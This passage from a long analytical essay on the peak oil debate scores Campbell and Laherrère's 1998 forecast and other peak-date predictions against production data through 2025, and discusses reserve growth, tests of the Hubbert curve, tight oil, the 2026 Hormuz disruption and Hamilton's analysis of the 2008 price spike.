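According to Thompson and colleagues, reserve growth outside the United States had added 171 Gb by the end of 2003, which was 28% of the amount the USGS had predicted, in 27% of the forecast period. New discoveries were well behind, at 11% of the predicted amount. Bentley replied that better records could explain much of the apparent growth. He had some evidence for this. Another count for the same years found 465 Gb of growth worldwide, but only 175 Gb of that was growth in the usual sense, and the rest came from new and revised data.

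Thompson and colleagues then compared the 2000 and 2007 editions of the IHS database and found that estimates for the older fields had risen by 11%. More than half of the increase came from Saudi Arabia and Iran, where outsiders could verify very little. They concluded that reserve growth was real, large and not mainly a result of cautious reporting, but that it might slow as production moved to newer, smaller and offshore fields. They said it was "at best" premature to claim that the USGS estimate had been discredited.

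The critics therefore had much better evidence on whether reserve growth exists. But reserve growth has a smaller effect on the peak date than one might expect from the totals. Raising Campbell and Laherrère's 1,800 Gb by the 373 Gb that IHS expected would move the midpoint from 2002 to about 2010, at the 1997 rate of production. Adding the full 612 Gb would move it to about 2015. The critics also needed large new discoveries or new kinds of oil to get a much later date by the same rule.

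### Checking work based on a private database

Lynch complained that Campbell and Laherrère published results but not research, and that hardly anyone could reproduce their work without the database. When he criticised their work in an online forum in 2002, he received the reply, "Your problem is that you do not have any reliable database".

Bentley pointed out that some P50 totals were public. The USGS assessment gave them for each country at the end of 1995, data companies released some in their publicity, and Laherrère had published many more. Outsiders could use these sources to check the totals that Campbell and Laherrère started with, but not the changes they made to individual fields. Those changes involved a lot of judgement. Campbell wrote in his July 2003 article that it was almost impossible to get unequivocal data, and that modellers had to use "common sense and experience" to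 remove the worst anomalies.

Secrecy about reserve data also limited the critics. Thompson and colleagues note that independent auditors had not checked most of the reserve estimates in the global databases. IHS knew its data better than anyone, but its much larger estimate of future growth was also a judgement.

### Tests of the bell curve

Linden accused the forecasters of keeping most of Hubbert's assumptions, including a symmetrical rise and fall. Lynch found that only 8 of the 51 non-OPEC countries in Campbell's 2003 book followed a bell curve. John Attarian, an economist who defended the forecasters in *Oil & Gas Journal*'s Letters (2003), dismissed this criticism as "Much ado about nothing". Hubbert had written that the curve could have infinitely many shapes and that what mattered was that the amount of oil was finite. Lynch answered that the real dispute was whether the recoverable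 amount was fixed and well measured. Attarian was right that an irregular curve does not make oil infinite, but knowing that oil is finite is not enough to predict when production will peak.

Laherrère himself discussed the curve's limits in *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000), where he noted that Hubbert's 1974 study gave no equations. In 2009, UKERC judged that the arguments for bell-shaped curves "are not rigorous in general". A method can still work without a good theory behind it, so it also needs testing.

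Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, which later appeared in the *Journal of Forecasting*, tested it on a simulated world. They built a computer model of the oil industry from 1900 to 2100, in which prices, exploration, technology and substitutes all affected each other. The simulated world had slightly more than 5,000 Gb in the ground, produced about 2,700 Gb and reached its peak around 2020. Sterman and Richardson then applied Hubbert's method to the simulated data as if they did not know the answer. The method assumes that

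$$\ln\left(\frac{U}{D}-1\right) = c-bt$$

where *D* is all the oil discovered by time *t* (past production plus recoverable reserves), *U* is ultimate recovery, and *b* and *c* are constants. They tried many values of *U* and kept the one for which the points lay closest to a straight line.

| Simulated data up to | Estimated ultimate recovery (Gb) |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Infinite |
| 1980 | 5,500 to 6,500 |
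| 1990 | 3,500 to 3,800 |
| 2000 | Within 11% of the true total |
| 2040 | True total, about 2,700 |

The experiment is fairly favourable to Hubbert's method, which became accurate about twenty years before the peak even though the simulated production curve was not symmetrical. Its earlier estimates were too high, so fitting this curve does not automatically produce a pessimistic estimate. Campbell's estimates started too low and rose, which suggests that his errors came more from his data on reserves and discoveries than from the curve fitting.

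But forecasters can rely on this result only if they already know that the peak is less than about twenty years away. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Debate over peak-oil issue boiling over, with major implications for industry, society*, Leo Drollas of the Centre for Global Energy Studies described a similar difficulty with the real data. He said the record up to 1973 could not show whether ultimate recovery would be 2,000 Gb or 3,000 Gb, and that OPEC's policies distorted the record after that. The simulation was also easier to forecast than reality, because its reserve data were perfect and its technology improved smoothly, without suddenly opening up a new kind of rock.

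Sterman and Richardson also tested a method that the USGS had used, which estimates the oil in unexplored rock from the results in explored rock. Its estimates rose for decades and peaked more than 30% above the amount produced in the simulation, partly because it projected past improvements in recovery too far ahead. They then fell back to about 3,000 Gb. Estimates of ultimate recovery can rise for a long time while the oil is running down, so critics cannot conclude from past increases that the estimates will keep rising.

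Oil & Gas Journal's *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1* applied Hubbert's method to California's San Joaquin Valley and the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. The method underestimated recovery in both, because early reserve reports left out later growth.

Brandt (2004), in *Testing Hubbert*, compared the bell curve with real production records. The version published in 2007 covered 139 regions, from American states to whole continents. Brandt found that output usually declined more slowly than it had risen. If output grows at a steady rate *g* before the peak and shrinks at a steady rate *d* afterwards, the share of the oil produced by the peak is

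$$\frac{d}{g+d}$$

With growth of 6% and a decline of 3%, for example, the peak comes when a region has produced only a third of its oil. This supports Bentley's argument that, for a given ultimate recovery, the peak comes earlier than the midpoint rule implies. But it also supports the critics. The world had produced 800 Gb by the end of 1997 without peaking, so if it followed this pattern, its ultimate recovery had to be more than 2,400 Gb, far above the 1,800 Gb that Campbell and Laherrère were using.

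## What production did, and which dates failed

The critics made most of their case before anyone could know the outcome. World output of crude oil and condensate averaged 65.8 Mb/d in 1997, the year before "The End of Cheap Oil" appeared. In 2025 it averaged a record 85.8 Mb/d, 30% higher.

The table's figures for crude oil and condensate come from the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018) up to 2014 and from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) after that. The all-liquids column starts in 2005, with EIA data that Fabius Maximus compiled. "At least" marks Energy Institute totals that include natural gas liquids but not biofuels, synthetic fuels or refinery gains. The last figure is world consumption of all liquids, which is close to production.

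| Year | Crude oil and condensate (Mb/d) | All liquids (Mb/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 65.8 | – |
| 2005 | 73.9 | About 85 |
| 2010 | 74.9 | 88.1 |
| 2014 | 78.3 | 93.2 |
| 2018 | 83.6 | At least 95.0 |
| 2020 | 77.1 | At least 88.9 |
| 2024 | 82.9 | At least 97.2 |
| 2025 | 85.8 | About 106 |

The Energy Institute's crude figure for 2015 is almost 1 Mb/d higher than the EIA's, so a small part of the rise after 2014 comes from the change of source.

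Output rose by 6.6 Mb/d between 2002 and 2005 but by only 1 Mb/d over the next six years, which persuaded many people that the peak had arrived. Growth picked up again in 2012. The United States and Canada, which produce most of the world's tight oil and tar sands, account for nearly all of the net increase between 2010 and 2025, so some of the forecasters maintain that conventional oil did peak. That claim is separate from the dates scored here.

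The production record set in 2018 lasted seven years. Demand collapsed in the 2020 pandemic, and OPEC and its allies then held back some of their output. Peak Oil Barrel (2024) reported in September that the EIA expected 2025 to beat the annual record and November 2025 to beat the monthly record of November 2018. Production did beat the annual record in 2025, partly because Saudi Arabia and its partners reversed their cuts. Ovi's *Record High February World Oil Production* reports another high in February 2026.

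### Why the fall in 2026 does not count as a peak

At the end of that month, war broke out with Iran and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 Mb/d of crude oil and refined products had been passing. In March, the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. World supply of all liquids fell from about 107.9 Mb/d in February to 95.1 in April, according to the report's May issue. By October it had recovered to 105.4 Mb/d, still 2.9 Mb/d less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

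This fall in production happened because the Gulf producers could not ship what they pumped, not because of depletion. They still had their oil and their wells, but by May they had shut in more than 14 Mb/d, according to Zawya's *Global oil supply to plunge below demand this year on Iran war* (2026).

The recovery also points to the strait as the cause, since a ceasefire would not restore output from depleted fields. When a ceasefire let some tankers through in June, world supply rose by 4.1 Mb/d in a single month, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Oil market recovery clouded as Hormuz ceasefire collapses*. It rose by another 5.3 Mb/d between August and October. Producers outside the Gulf could still expand, and the EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecasts an American record of 13.8 Mb/d.

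If anything, the war slightly delays depletion. From March to September, world supply averaged 8 Mb/d less than a year earlier. The total reduction is about 1.7 Gb, or roughly twenty days of the world's crude output, and most of that oil is still in the ground.

Oil production may never exceed its 2025 level. The IEA names electric vehicles and better fuel efficiency among the reasons demand for road fuel is recovering slowly, and high prices may speed up both. If 2025 does remain the peak, war and weaker demand would have caused the decline, whereas the forecasters expected the world to want more oil and be unable to produce it.

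### The scoring rule

A claimed peak year fails here if average annual output of the same category of oil is at least 1 Mb/d higher in a later year. A range of years fails if a later year exceeds every year in the range by that margin. The test uses annual averages because monthly output is erratic, and a 1 Mb/d margin because revisions and differences between agencies can be almost that large.

The rule can only show that a forecast was wrong. Anyone who scored the forecasts in 2024 might have concluded that the peak had passed, because no year had beaten 2018 for production of crude oil and condensate.

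It also treats a near miss and a large error alike. For crude oil and condensate, though, each forecast's minimum error is easy to work out. Production so far was highest in 2025, so the peak must be in 2025 or later, and a forecast of 2008 was at least 17 years too early.

### Campbell's and ASPO's dates

The Energy Institute's main production series covers nearly the same liquids as Campbell's "all categories", so the two can be compared fairly directly. In late 2008, Campbell modelled output peaking that year at 81.0 Mb/d. Actual output was 91.7 Mb/d in 2015 and 100.6 Mb/d in 2025.

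The other peak dates that ASPO gave in 2007 and 2008 for all categories, which were 2007, 2010 and 2011, also failed. World output of all liquids in 2010 was 88.1 Mb/d including biofuels and refinery gains, so output in Campbell's narrower category must have been lower, but by 2015 output in that category was well above 88.1 Mb/d. Since 2011, output of crude oil and condensate alone has risen by almost 11 Mb/d, which is more than the world's entire output of natural gas liquids in 2015.

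The forecast decline was less accurate than the forecast peak date. In the 2008 model, output fell by about 2.1% a year after the peak, to about 56 Mb/d in 2025. Actual output was 44 Mb/d higher, a difference larger than OPEC's total production that year.

Campbell's earlier dates for a peak in world oil production also failed. In 1991 he forecast a peak around 1995, but crude output rose by 1.4 Mb/d in 1996. The 2004 warning that output could peak as early as 2005 did not fail until 2010, when production was about 1 Mb/d above its 2005 level, just enough to meet the margin for failure. In October 2010 Campbell still placed the peak between 2005 and 2008, but output in 2012 was 2 Mb/d higher than in any of those years.

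His last statement, made in December 2018, was that the peak was "imminent", which is too vague to score. He was writing about all categories of oil, and by 2023 output including natural gas liquids was 1.4 Mb/d above its 2018 level. His statement looked rather good for a while because crude output alone had just set a monthly record that stood for years.

The Uppsala group's dates have failed too. Aleklett and his colleagues thought in 2009 that production had very probably passed its maximum. Robelius's much wider range, 2008 to 2018, was not disproved until 2023 if natural gas liquids are counted, or 2025 if they are not. The group's projection of 75 Mb/d for 2030 can't be checked yet, but output would have to fall by nearly 6% a year from its 2025 level to reach it.

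### The forecasts on Hirsch's list

In 2005 Hirsch collected forecasts from a wider group, including an Iranian oil executive (Bakhtiari), an American investment banker (Matthew Simmons), the editor of a British petroleum journal (Chris Skrebowski) and a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (David Goodstein). The list appeared in two versions, with Lynch in the February report and Pang Xiongqi, a Chinese petroleum specialist, in the October article.

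The table scores the forecasts on crude oil and condensate because the list does not define an oil category for each one. The table treats "around 2010" as 2009 to 2011.

| Forecaster | Claimed peak | Highest output in those years (Mb/d) | First year at least 1 Mb/d higher | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhtiari | 2006–2007 | 73.6 | 2010 | Failed |
| Simmons | 2007–2009 | 74.3 | 2012 | Failed |
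| Skrebowski | After 2007 | – | – | Too vague |
| Deffeyes | Before 2009 | 74.3 | 2012 | Failed |
| Goodstein | Before 2010 | 74.3 | 2012 | Failed |
| Campbell | Around 2010 | 74.9 | 2012 | Failed |
| World Energy Council | After 2010 | – | – | Too vague |
| Pang | 2012 | 76.4 | 2014 | Failed |
| Laherrère | 2010–2020 | 83.6 | 2025 | Failed |
| CERA | After 2020 | – | – | Too vague |
| Shell | 2025 or later | – | – | Too vague |
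| Lynch | No visible peak | – | – | Still open |

Everyone in the table who gave a latest possible year was wrong, and so was the EIA's case for 2016, also on the list. Campbell's entry fails as a forecast of world oil production, which is how Hirsch presented it, but the article Hirsch cited for it was about regular conventional oil.

Laherrère came closest. His range covered eleven years, and for crude oil and condensate it failed only in 2025, when output passed the 2018 record by 2.2 Mb/d. He had worked from much the same data as Campbell, so the wider range probably helped him more than any better information about the oil.

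The four forecasts marked "too vague" give an earliest year for the peak but no latest one. All four limits have held, because output was higher in 2025 than in any earlier year. Only a heavy revision of the statistics could now prove them wrong. Some were still risky when they were made. CERA's limit, given in 2004, ruled out a peak in the next sixteen years and would have been wrong if output had never passed its 2018 record. Skrebowski's ruled out only about four years.

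Lynch's forecast is open for a different reason. A long decline caused by depletion would contradict it, but none has happened. Because the forecast has no deadline, it could remain open for decades.

### Deffeyes and the year 2009

Deffeyes was the most definite of the group. In his 2001 book *Hubbert's Peak*, he expected world oil production to peak around 2005, or at least between 2003 and 2006. He wrote that there was "nothing plausible that could postpone the peak until 2009". In late 2009, he still thought output was unlikely ever to return to its 2005 level.

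According to the EIA, crude output averaged 73.9 Mb/d in 2005 and 74.3 Mb/d in 2008, a difference too small to settle whether it had peaked in 2005. Output dipped to 73.1 Mb/d in 2009, then reached 74.9 Mb/d in 2010, just enough to meet the 1 Mb/d margin over 2005. By 2025 it was about 16% above the 2005 level.

Deffeyes's date of 2005 was a very good forecast of when growth would pause. Output stopped growing quickly that year, four years after he published the date, and stayed between 73 and 75 Mb/d until 2011. But he had predicted a permanent maximum rather than a pause.

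His argument about technology has the same gap. He reasoned that no project begun in 2001 could substantially change the peak year, because new oil takes so long to develop. He was roughly right about the speed. American crude output was 5.8 Mb/d in 2001 and still only 5.3 Mb/d in 2009. But the peak is the year of highest output of all time, so oil that arrives ten years after the expected peak can still change the date by lifting output above the old maximum, as tight oil did.

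### The side claims of 1998

Campbell and Laherrère made several other predictions in "The End of Cheap Oil", and these help to show which parts of their analysis worked.

They expected British and Norwegian oil output to peak around the turn of the millennium, and both did. British output peaked in 1999 at 2.7 Mb/d and Norwegian output in 2001 at 3.2 Mb/d. By 2025 British output had fallen by 77% and Norwegian output by 42%, although Norway's had recovered somewhat from a low in 2019. The prediction has held for about a quarter of a century, despite large swings in the oil price and steady improvements in drilling.

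Their forecast for the Gulf was badly wrong. They expected the Middle Eastern members of OPEC to pass 30% of the world oil business within two years and quite probably to reach 50% by 2010. The EIA reports figures for a nearly identical group, the Persian Gulf nations, which produced 27% of the world's crude in 1997 and 29% in 2010. A 50% share in 2010 would have meant about 37 Mb/d, but the Gulf nations produced 21.7 Mb/d. Their share was still about 30% in 2025.

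The mistake mainly concerned producers outside the Persian Gulf. A caption in the article described a peak in their output as apparently "imminent". Their output instead rose from 47.7 Mb/d in 1997 to 53.2 Mb/d in 2010, before tight oil had made much difference, and to about 60 Mb/d in 2025. Because these producers kept expanding, the world did not need the Gulf to fill a widening supply gap.

Russia contributed a large part of the early increase. Campbell and Laherrère had written that oil production in the former Soviet Union followed Hubbert curves "quite faithfully", and production there had fallen by 45% since 1987. A single-peaked curve would have kept falling, but Russian output rose from 5.9 Mb/d in 1997 to 9.4 in 2007. By 2019 the former Soviet countries were producing about 14.2 Mb/d, compared with 11.7 in 1980. The break-up of the Soviet economy had caused much of the earlier fall,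 and a curve fitted to production cannot show whether a decline comes from economic collapse or depletion.

The North Sea was an easier case because Britain and Norway had no comparable political collapse and did not hold back large amounts of oil. Their production mostly reflected the state of their fields.

### Has the world used up its 1,800 billion barrels?

Campbell and Laherrère's other main claim was that about 1,000 Gb of conventional oil remained at the end of 1997, when the world had produced just over 800 Gb. Annual figures for crude oil and condensate from 1998 to 2025 add up to another 777 Gb. This brought total production to about 1,580 Gb by the end of 2025, or 88% of the 1,800 Gb of conventional oil they estimated the world would ever produce.

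So the world has not yet produced more oil than their estimate of 1,800 Gb. At the 2025 rate of about 31 Gb a year, cumulative output of crude oil and condensate will pass that figure around 2033. This output includes tight oil and tar sands, which the estimate excluded, so conventional oil alone will take longer to reach 1,800 Gb.

But the estimate is already very hard to believe as a total for crude oil and condensate. If it were right, about 250 Gb would have been left at the start of 2025, and the world would have produced more than 12% of that oil in one year. The highest rate Aleklett's group had found in any region was about 7%. Even a 7% rate would require an ultimate recovery of about 2,000 Gb.

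The case against 1,800 Gb is weaker for conventional oil, which can be roughly isolated by subtracting all Canadian output since 1997 and all American output above its 2008 level. This removes about 63 Gb in total and cuts 2025 production from 86 to 72 Mb/d. With an ultimate of 1,800 Gb, the world would then have used more than 8% of its remaining conventional oil in 2025. An ultimate of only about 1,870 Gb, close to Campbell and Laherrère's estimate, would lower that rate to 7%.

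However, 7% was roughly Britain's rate, and Britain drained its offshore fields unusually quickly. If the world were depleting its conventional oil at the American peak rate of 2.6%, ultimate recovery would be about 2,500 Gb. The true total is probably well above 1,800 Gb, but production so far is not enough to determine by how much.

Production gives a firmer test of the midpoint rule. Cumulative world production passed 900 Gb, half of the 1,800 Gb ultimate, in early 2002, when output was about 67 Mb/d. The world has since produced nearly 680 Gb more, and output in 2025 was more than a quarter higher than in 2002.

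## Whether the levelling-off of conventional oil and the 2008 price spike vindicate the forecasters

Defenders of the forecasts mostly accept these production figures. They argue that production of conventional oil, the main subject of the 1998 article, stopped growing at about the time Campbell and Laherrère expected, and that the growth came from other kinds of oil. They also point to the price, which rose from $20 a barrel at the end of 2001 to $145 in July 2008.

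### The case for the forecasters

World output of crude oil and condensate stayed between 73 and 75 Mb/d from 2005 to 2011. Energy Bulletin puts the conventional part at 73 Mb/d in May 2005 and at 73.3 Mb/d in July 2008, its highest level. High prices in those years gave companies a strong reason to pump more, and they tried. An analyst quoted by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy put the industry's spending on exploration and production since 2005 at $4 trillion. Depletion is an obvious explanation for why conventional output hardly moved despite that spending.

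In November 2010 the IEA thought that conventional oil production had probably peaked in 2006, National Geographic (2010) reported. In the agency's main scenario, crude output "never regains its all-time peak of 70 million barrels per day". *The IEA's new peak*, a commentary published by Resilience, mocked the agency for having previously denied that conventional oil would peak in our lifetime. That is a little unfair, because the IEA had forecast in its 1998 outlook that conventional oil would peak well before 2020, according to S&P Global.

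In his 2019 review, Bardi concedes that the forecasters missed the date of the world peak and misjudged unconventional oil. He still thinks they gave a valuable warning, and that the historical data never provided "compelling reasons" to dismiss the idea. In his view, people rejected it from the mid-2000s because it conflicted with their belief in economic growth. He is right that the data did not justify rejecting it then, since world output did not clearly contradict the forecasts until after 2010. By 2019, though, the data gave good reason to reject the forecast dates, even for readers who accepted that oil is finite.

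Bentley and Laherrère have continued to defend the analysis with newer data. The Petroleum Analysis Centre's *oil data and analysis* summarises two of their papers. In 2020 Bentley and two co-authors used estimates from Campbell, Laherrère and three data companies to argue that limited resources explain the plateau in conventional oil. In 2022 Laherrère, Charles Hall and Bentley put the peak of conventional oil at 2019 and the peak of all liquids at around 2040.

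### Which oil the forecasts were about

Campbell and Laherrère's restriction to conventional oil was already in their 1995 study, so they did not add it after the event. But in 1998 they claimed both that conventional oil production would soon stop growing and that other kinds of oil would not arrive fast enough to make up for it. Their warnings about the economy depended on both claims, since petrol made from tight oil works as well as petrol made from conventional oil. The first claim was roughly right, but the second was wrong. The IEA's statement does not change that, because natural gas liquids and unconventional oil grew strongly in the same scenario, according to Resilience's *IEA World Energy Outlook 2010 Now Out; a Preliminary Look*.

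Defenders of the forecasts can reply that the newer liquids are worse. Output of all liquids rose by about 21 Mb/d between 2005 and 2025, but crude oil and condensate supplied only 12 Mb/d of the increase. Much of the rest is ethane, propane, butane and biofuels, as a late-2025 column carried by Magzter stressed, and Energy Bulletin notes that such liquids contain less energy per barrel. This is a good reason to use the crude series instead of all liquids, but it doesn't help the forecasts much, because the crude series grew too, and tight oil is ordinary light crude once extracted.

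At ASPO's Lisbon conference in May 2005, Laherrère (2005) said in *Forecasting production from discovery* that he and Campbell had been wrong "by giving forecasts only for crude oil". The world was then producing 73 Mb/d of crude but using 84 Mb/d of liquids, and he wanted ASPO's graphs to cover all liquids. He said this before anyone knew how the forecasts would turn out, so it is much better evidence of what the forecasters thought mattered than anything they wrote afterwards.

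He also forecast that output of all liquids would peak around 2010 or, if a depression cut demand, follow a "bumpy plateau" with chaotic prices. This fit the next six years very well, but then output started growing again.

The table compares estimates that Laherrère made with different co-authors over 24 years. The 2005 figures for conventional oil cover crude oil excluding extra-heavy oil, and the exact definition may differ in the other years.

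| | 1998 | 2005 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate recovery, conventional (Gb) | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Peak, conventional | Before 2010 | "Now" | 2019 |
| Ultimate recovery, all liquids (Gb) | – | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Peak, all liquids | Before 2008 | About 2010 | About 2040 |

For all liquids, the category he had called the right one, the peak moved by thirty years between 2005 and 2022.

The 2022 estimate also undermines the calculation behind the 1998 date. If ultimate recovery of conventional oil is 2,500 Gb, about 1,700 Gb remained at the end of 1997, 70% more than Campbell and Laherrère thought. Cumulative production of crude oil and condensate reached the new midpoint, 1,250 Gb, around the end of 2014, almost thirteen years after it passed the midpoint implied by 1,800 Gb. When the plateau began in 2005, the world would have produced only about 40% of its conventional oil. That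 is within the range at which Bentley says regions have peaked, so the plateau could still reflect depletion. But in that case the 1998 method would have given roughly the right date from a total that was far too low.

Other defenders have switched between the two categories. Chapman, in *The end of Peak Oil?*, defines peak oil as the maximum output of conventional oil and argues that it has arrived. He then asks how society should respond to "decreasing supplies of one of our most important energy sources". A peak in conventional oil does not imply decreasing supplies if output of other oil grows faster than conventional output falls, as it did.

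### Whether the plateau has held

Sources disagree on when conventional oil peaked. Campbell put the peak of regular conventional oil in 2005, and the IEA put the peak of crude in 2006. The highest month in Energy Bulletin's figures was in 2008, and the 2022 paper gives 2019. Because output was nearly flat, analysts can arrive at any of these dates by moving a few fields into or out of the conventional category or by revising output by a percent or two.

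Excluding Canadian output and any American output above its 2008 level, the world produced about 71 Mb/d of crude oil and condensate in 2005 and 72 Mb/d in 2025. The difference is no larger than the usual disagreement between statistical agencies, so conventional oil production has been roughly flat for twenty years. A stricter definition that left out deepwater oil would probably show a decline.

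Output outside the United States followed a similar pattern, with some growth after 2005 and no sustained fall. Part of the growth came from Canada's tar sands, which these figures include. Output averaged about 69 Mb/d in 2005. Peak Oil Barrel's *April World and Non-OPEC Oil Production Drops* gives a peak of 72.7 Mb/d in November 2018, and the blog's *June World and Non-OPEC Oil Production Rise* gives 70.7 Mb/d for June 2025.

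The forecasters had expected conventional output to fall after the plateau, by 3.3% a year in Campbell's 1997 model. At that rate, it would have dropped from 67 Mb/d in 2008 to about 38 Mb/d in 2025. Actual output is roughly estimated to be 34 Mb/d higher, a gap far larger than the production of the world's deepwater fields. The long plateau therefore supports the claim that conventional oil would stop growing but contradicts the predicted decline, even when only conventional oil is counted, as the defenders prefer.

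Depletion also explains only part of the plateau. It is a fairly convincing explanation for 2005 to 2011, when prices were high most of the time and conventional producers still could not raise output much. After 2014, tight oil helped to bring prices down, which gave companies less reason to invest in conventional fields, and OPEC and its allies later held back output on purpose. When they relaxed their limits in 2025, output outside the United States rose by 0.8 Mb/d in June alone, according to Peak Oil Barrel, which is too fast for geology to have been what was holding that oil back.

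### Whether anyone could have foreseen tight oil

In 1998 Campbell and Laherrère doubted that companies could develop unconventional oil quickly. Their doubts were reasonable for heavy oil and tar sands, which were what they had in mind. In *Understanding Crude Oil Prices*, the economist James Hamilton (2008) reported that Canada's tar sands were producing 1.3 Mb/d. Shortages of water, natural gas, pipelines, labour and capital made production hard to expand, and the Canadian industry expected it to reach only 4 Mb/d by 2020, which is growth of about 0.2 Mb/d a year.

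American output grew three times as fast, by about 0.7 Mb/d a year between 2008 and 2019, mostly because of tight oil. The main difference is that a tar sands mine is a single huge investment that takes years to complete, while a company can drill and fracture a shale well in a few months, learn from it and repeat the process thousands of times.

It would be harsh to blame anyone for not predicting this in 1998. In the year that American output reached its low, even Hamilton, an expert with no stake in the forecasts, wrote that it was "still unclear" what new energy source could put a ceiling on the price of oil.

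However, forecasters could have allowed for a new technology without naming it. In its 1998 outlook, the IEA filled the expected gap between demand and conventional supply with unconventional oil that it labelled "unidentified". S&P Global calls this "largely prophetic", which is too generous, since the outlook barely mentioned American shale and the IEA needed something to make supply match demand. But even an unexplained allowance proved more accurate than none. The forecasters also had a historical reason to make one, because the Hubbert paper that inspired them described how the seismograph had given Illinois a second, higher peak.

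The oil itself was also already known. Economics from the Top Down (2020), a blog whose author thinks the excitement about shale is unwarranted, argues that none of the shale oil now in production is a new discovery. (The blog confuses shale oil with oil shale and calls it solid.) The author sees this as a reason for pessimism, because the oil is finite and explorers are not finding more. But the same fact exposes a weakness in the forecasters' method. Campbell and Laherrère used the decline in discoveries to estimate how much oil was left, and a large new source came from rock geologists already knew about.

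This excuse weakens with time. In December 2010, two months after Hirsch had predicted a decline within two to five years, the journalist John Tierney noted in a newspaper column that American oil output was rising, that shale gas had pushed the gas price to less than half its level of five years earlier, and that the Department of Energy projected two more decades of growth in American oil production. In February 2012, Bardi admitted in Resilience's *The fate of new truths* that the forecasters' model left out the effect of prices, but argued that production could at best stay constant. World crude output rose by about 1.5 Mb/d that year.

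### Hamilton's explanation of the 2008 price spike

Earlier oil shocks had mostly followed wars, revolutions or embargoes that suddenly removed oil from the market. Hamilton (2009), in *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08*, found no such loss in 2008. Instead, production stopped growing while demand continued to rise.

World output of all liquids was about 85 million barrels a day (Mb/d) in 2005, when oil cost $55 a barrel. The world economy then grew by 10% in two years. Hamilton estimated that at $55 people would have wanted 90.5 Mb/d by the first half of 2008, but only 85.5 Mb/d was available. The price therefore had to rise until demand fell by 5 Mb/d. China's consumption grew by 0.87 Mb/d between 2005 and 2007, while the United States, Europe and Japan together cut theirs by 0.79 Mb/d.

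How far the price must rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their consumption when the price rises by 1%. In Hamilton's calculation,

$$P = 55\left(\frac{90.5}{85.5}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

Hamilton gives the first two results below. The third uses his estimate of how strongly Americans responded to higher prices between 1978 and 1981, when they had more time to adjust.

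| Elasticity | Price needed to remove 5 Mb/d of demand |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | $142 |
| 0.10 | $97 |
| 0.26 | $68 |

The same shortage can produce a price of $68 or $142, depending on how easily people can use less oil. Studies supported a short-run price elasticity of demand for crude between about 0.05 and 0.10, so a spike to $142 was possible without any further loss of supply. The height of the spike is therefore very weak evidence of how much oil was left in the ground.

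Some people blamed speculators instead. The fund manager Michael Masters told the US Senate that investors had put about $250 billion into commodity funds and driven up the price. Hamilton thought speculation might have played some part, but pointed out that if the price had been higher than supply and demand required, unsold oil should have piled up. American refiners' stocks were unusually low in late 2007 and early 2008.

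Depletion helps explain why production stalled. Output was falling in the North Sea and at Cantarell, Mexico's largest field. Saudi output also fell, by 0.85 Mb/d between 2005 and 2007, when many analysts had expected it to rise, but Hamilton called the cause "a matter of conjecture". The giant Ghawar field might have been running down, or the government might have chosen to pump less. In April 2008 King Abdullah said he had ordered some new finds left in the ground for future generations. By Hamilton's formula, an extra 0.85 Mb/d in early 2008 would have lowered the price from $142 to about $120, so a fair share of the spike came from a decline whose cause is unsettled.

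### What the later falls in price mean

By the end of December 2008, oil cost $40 a barrel, less than in 2005. The recession explains only part of the fall. Hamilton calculated that even a 10% drop in world economic activity would only have returned demand to its 2005 level. He thought people were also responding, after a delay, to the earlier high prices, for example by buying more efficient cars. In the third quarter of 2008, Americans used almost 10% less oil than a year earlier.

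In his 2008 paper, Hamilton considered a more direct way for depletion to raise the price of oil. Owners who expect a finite resource to become scarcer can leave it in the ground and sell it later, so buyers have to pay them more than the cost of production. Economists call the difference a scarcity rent, and in theory it should rise at the rate of interest. Hamilton thought this rent might have started to matter by 2008, but the evidence was mixed. In October 2007, contracts for oil delivered years later were cheaper than contracts for the near future, whereas a growing rent should make later oil more expensive. The price collapse in late 2008 was even harder to explain this way, since the world had almost as much oil left in December as in July.

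High prices returned after the recession, and in August 2013 Bardi wrote that the "peakers" had won their bet. Oil was at about $100, and he thought a return to relatively low prices and steady growth in output "seems impossible". In the second half of 2014, the price fell by about 50%. CIRSD, a policy research centre, compares this fall to the 1986 crash, because in both cases output outside OPEC had boomed for several years while demand was weak.

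In *Oil and the Global Economy*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued while prices were still high that they reflected low investment in the 1990s, when oil was cheap. Oil projects take so long that companies tend to invest too little and then too much, and he thought prices might collapse again in five to ten years.

Depletion, a boom in demand and years of low investment each lead to high prices and flat production for a while, so the events of 2005 to 2008 are not enough to determine which mattered most. If depletion was the main cause, high prices should have brought little new oil over the following decade, whereas if low investment was the main cause, they should have brought a lot after a delay, and prices should then have fallen. World output of all liquids grew by 5 Mb/d between 2010 and 2014 and prices did fall, so the record fits Rogoff's explanation better.

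Low prices do not prove that oil is plentiful, however. Deming notes that oil briefly traded at a negative price in April 2020 and cost more than $100 a barrel by the spring of 2022. The world's resources hardly changed in between. An article in Resilience later listed misleading price signals among the points that peak oil analysts had missed. The title of the 1998 article has held up better than the date it predicted. Oil cost around $13 a barrel in 1998 and has not been that cheap for a full year since, even in the pandemic. The new oil that ended the shortage was more expensive to produce than the old.

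### The bet between Simmons and Tierney

Matthew Simmons, the investment banker on Hirsch's list, was unusual in betting money on a price. In August 2005 he predicted in *The New York Times Magazine* that oil, then about $65 a barrel, would more than triple within five years. Tierney, who wrote for the same newspaper, offered him a bet. Simmons would win $5,000 if oil averaged at least $200 a barrel over 2010, in 2005 dollars, and lose $5,000 if it did not. Rita Simon put up half of Tierney's stake. Her late husband, the economist Julian Simon, had won a famous bet in 1990 that the prices of five metals would fall.

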